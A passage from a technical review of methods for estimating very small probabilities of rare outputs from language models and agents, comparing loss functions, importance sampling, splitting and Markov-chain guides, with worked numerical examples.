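An underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or direct safety work to the wrong place. The choice of score determines how much each error counts. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$D(\mu,\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-\ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1,$$

which penalises underestimates much more heavily than a squared error on a logarithmic scale does:

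| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 1 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 4 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 4 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite |

Methods that search for inputs often return zero for the rarest tokens, so neither loss can compare them without an adjustment. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite:

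$$B(\mu,\hat\mu)=\int_\mu^{\hat\mu}\frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents infinite values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$ with $\varepsilon=0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

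The ranking of methods changed with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer transformers and tied with a method from Wu and Hilton on the two-layer one. At $\alpha = 2$, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tends to overestimate. Some of the differences for the rarest tokens may be noise, since a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives its reference value a relative standard error of about 48%.

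Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary squared relative error has the opposite problem. It never exceeds 1 for an underestimate, however severe. For an event with probability $10^{-9}$, 64,000 plain samples give an expected squared relative error of about 15,600, whereas a method that always returned zero would score 1. They instead report how many powers of ten cover the error in 95% of repeated estimates, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

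### Rare events in longer texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied 100-token continuations of one prompt, generated by TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often a continuation is very hard to read on a standard readability index, and how often its probability under the model is extremely high or low. Their method repeatedly cuts a text at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that makes extreme texts more common, and reweights the collected texts at the end.

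They compared this with 4.2 million plain samples, which used a similar number of tokens, over 400 million. Their method produced estimates orders of magnitude below the lowest that plain sampling could reach. However, there is no independent reference to check those estimates against, and when they doubled the length of the sampling process, some estimates changed by nearly their full value. The texts that scored as hardest to read often repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave many of them a high probability.

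Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could check. For most of them, the event was that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a text of $L$ tokens. Its probability is the expected value of

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin y_{<\ell}],$$

which adds up the model's own probability of $v$ at every step until $v$ appears. Every sampled text contributes to this sum, even if it never contains $v$. With about a million texts, they measured a probability of $3.97\times10^{-9}$ with a relative standard error of 0.74%, although plain counting would almost certainly have found no occurrences. An analyst could use the same formula for an agent if the unsafe action always begins with one particular token.

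The study's own method uses only whether the event occurred. It samples from a modified copy of the model and reweights the texts. The study covers 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, with probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$. For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, about 1,100 samples were typically enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling.

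Preparing the modified copy also takes computation, so the method is worthwhile only for rare events. The following events require three words in order within ten tokens, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Words | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from modified copy | Saving in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
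| a, the, king | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| the, was, connect | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

A saving of 0.017 times means the method was about 60 times less efficient than plain sampling. When the words of the last event could appear in any order, the saving fell to 11 times, even though the event was about three times as probable. The sampling model then has to cover several orderings, so it can miss more of the ways the event can occur.

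### A Markov chain as the guide

Both families of methods would work best with the probability that an unfinished run will eventually lead to the event. Yang and colleagues note that calculating this for a language model means adding up all possible continuations, about $10^{47}$ of them for ten tokens of GPT-2. For a small Markov chain, the calculation is easy. If $h_k(i)$ is the probability of reaching U from state $i$ within $k$ steps, then $h_k(U)=1$, $h_0(i)=0$ for every other state, and

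$$h_k(i)=\sum_j \hat P_{ij}\,h_{k-1}(j).$$

An analyst could use these values to rank unfinished runs for splitting. The network would still generate every continuation, and the analyst would compute the final estimate from the shares of the network's runs that pass each level. This requires only saving and resuming runs, which for an agent includes restoring its files and the rest of its environment.

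The values could also steer importance sampling. Let $z(y)$ be the abstract state after the network outputs $y$, with $k$ steps left after that. The sampling model would choose $y$ with probability

$$q(y\mid \text{past})=\frac{p(y\mid \text{past})\,h_k(z(y))}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid \text{past})\,h_k(z(y'))}.$$

If $h$ were exactly right for the network, every sampled run would reach the event and have weight $\mu$, so one run would be enough. If $h$ is wrong but positive wherever the event is still possible, the estimate remains unbiased, but the weights vary and the analyst needs more runs.

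An inaccurate chain can still be a useful guide, as the three-state example shows. With one added to the counts for B, the chain predicted that 8.8% of 100-step runs would reach U, while the true figure was 0.94%. If an analyst samples runs from this chain and weights each by the ratio of the network's probability to the chain's, about 1,100 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 10,500 runs sampled directly from the network. The chain works well for sampling because it reaches U about nine times as often as the network does and otherwise moves much like it.

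None of these studies of language models uses a Markov abstraction as a guide, so the proposal is an inference from the methods, not an experimental result. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) describes a related technique for Markov chains themselves, which estimates probabilities in one chain by sampling a second, biased chain and correcting with the likelihood ratio. The hidden Markov models of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, described earlier, calculate the probability that a text will meet a condition, which is the quantity needed for a guide.

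The idea may be hard to apply to a language model. If the abstract states are groups of hidden states, computing $q$ requires running the network on every possible next token. An agent whose state is its latest action needs less computation. The tool responses also cancel out of the weight, because the tools are the same for both models.

Ranking unfinished runs can also fail. Yang and colleagues tried a method that copies promising beginnings of texts, scoring each by the probability of the target token over the next two tokens. On ten events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$, it was only 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the copies all descended from a few beginnings. Scoring with a Markov chain could take more future tokens into account, but it could also concentrate the samples on a few beginnings.

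### When the guide misses a route

The estimate is unbiased only if the sampling model can produce every route to the event. A chain built from raw counts can easily violate this. In the three-state example, the chain gives U zero probability from every state, so $h$ is zero in both A and B and the formula for $q$ cannot be used. Smoothing would make $h$ positive, and here the arbitrary size of the smoothed value would affect only the estimate's variance.

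Suppose an event has a probability of 0.0001 and can be reached by two routes, with probabilities 0.00006 and 0.00004. The traces used to build the chain contain only the more common route. The sampling model guided by this chain takes that route half the time and never takes the other. With 1,000 samples, the estimate will be close to 0.00006, with a 95% interval of about 0.000056 to 0.000064. This interval excludes the true value, and more samples would narrow it around the same wrong estimate.

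Now suppose the sampling model takes the missed route with probability one in a million. The estimate is unbiased again, but 99.9% of experiments with 1,000 samples would still miss that route and give nearly the same wrong answer. In the remaining 0.1%, a single sample that takes the route has a weight of 40 and raises the estimate by 0.04, which is 400 times the true probability. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but that doesn't help an analyst who runs the experiment once.

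The sampled weights don't reveal this problem, since they are all equal in a typical experiment. Yang and colleagues caution that the usual check on how evenly the weights are spread can therefore miss it. In a small test, they prepared a sampling model for texts containing the word "connect", then used it for events that could also occur through other words. The error grew as they added alternatives. They also ran the method of Dorman and colleagues on five of their own token events. It found no occurrences of the three events with probabilities below $10^{-5}$, and they note that such a failure can happen even when the standard convergence check is satisfied. They used the same settings for every event, so tuning might have improved the results.

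As a safeguard, the analyst can draw some complete runs from the unmodified network. If these make up a tenth of the samples and the analyst calculates every weight from the mixture of the two models, no weight can exceed 10. The estimate then needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling, however bad the guide is. Angell and colleagues instead mix the original model's probabilities into each token. Their sampler can still produce any text the original model can, but if the original model's share is one tenth, the weight of a 100-token text is only guaranteed to stay below or at $10^{100}$.

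The safeguard limits the damage from a missed route, but the route is still hard to find. Of 1,000 samples, only 100 would be plain runs, and the chance that at least one of them takes the missed route is about 0.4%. The analyst would need about 75,000 plain runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.
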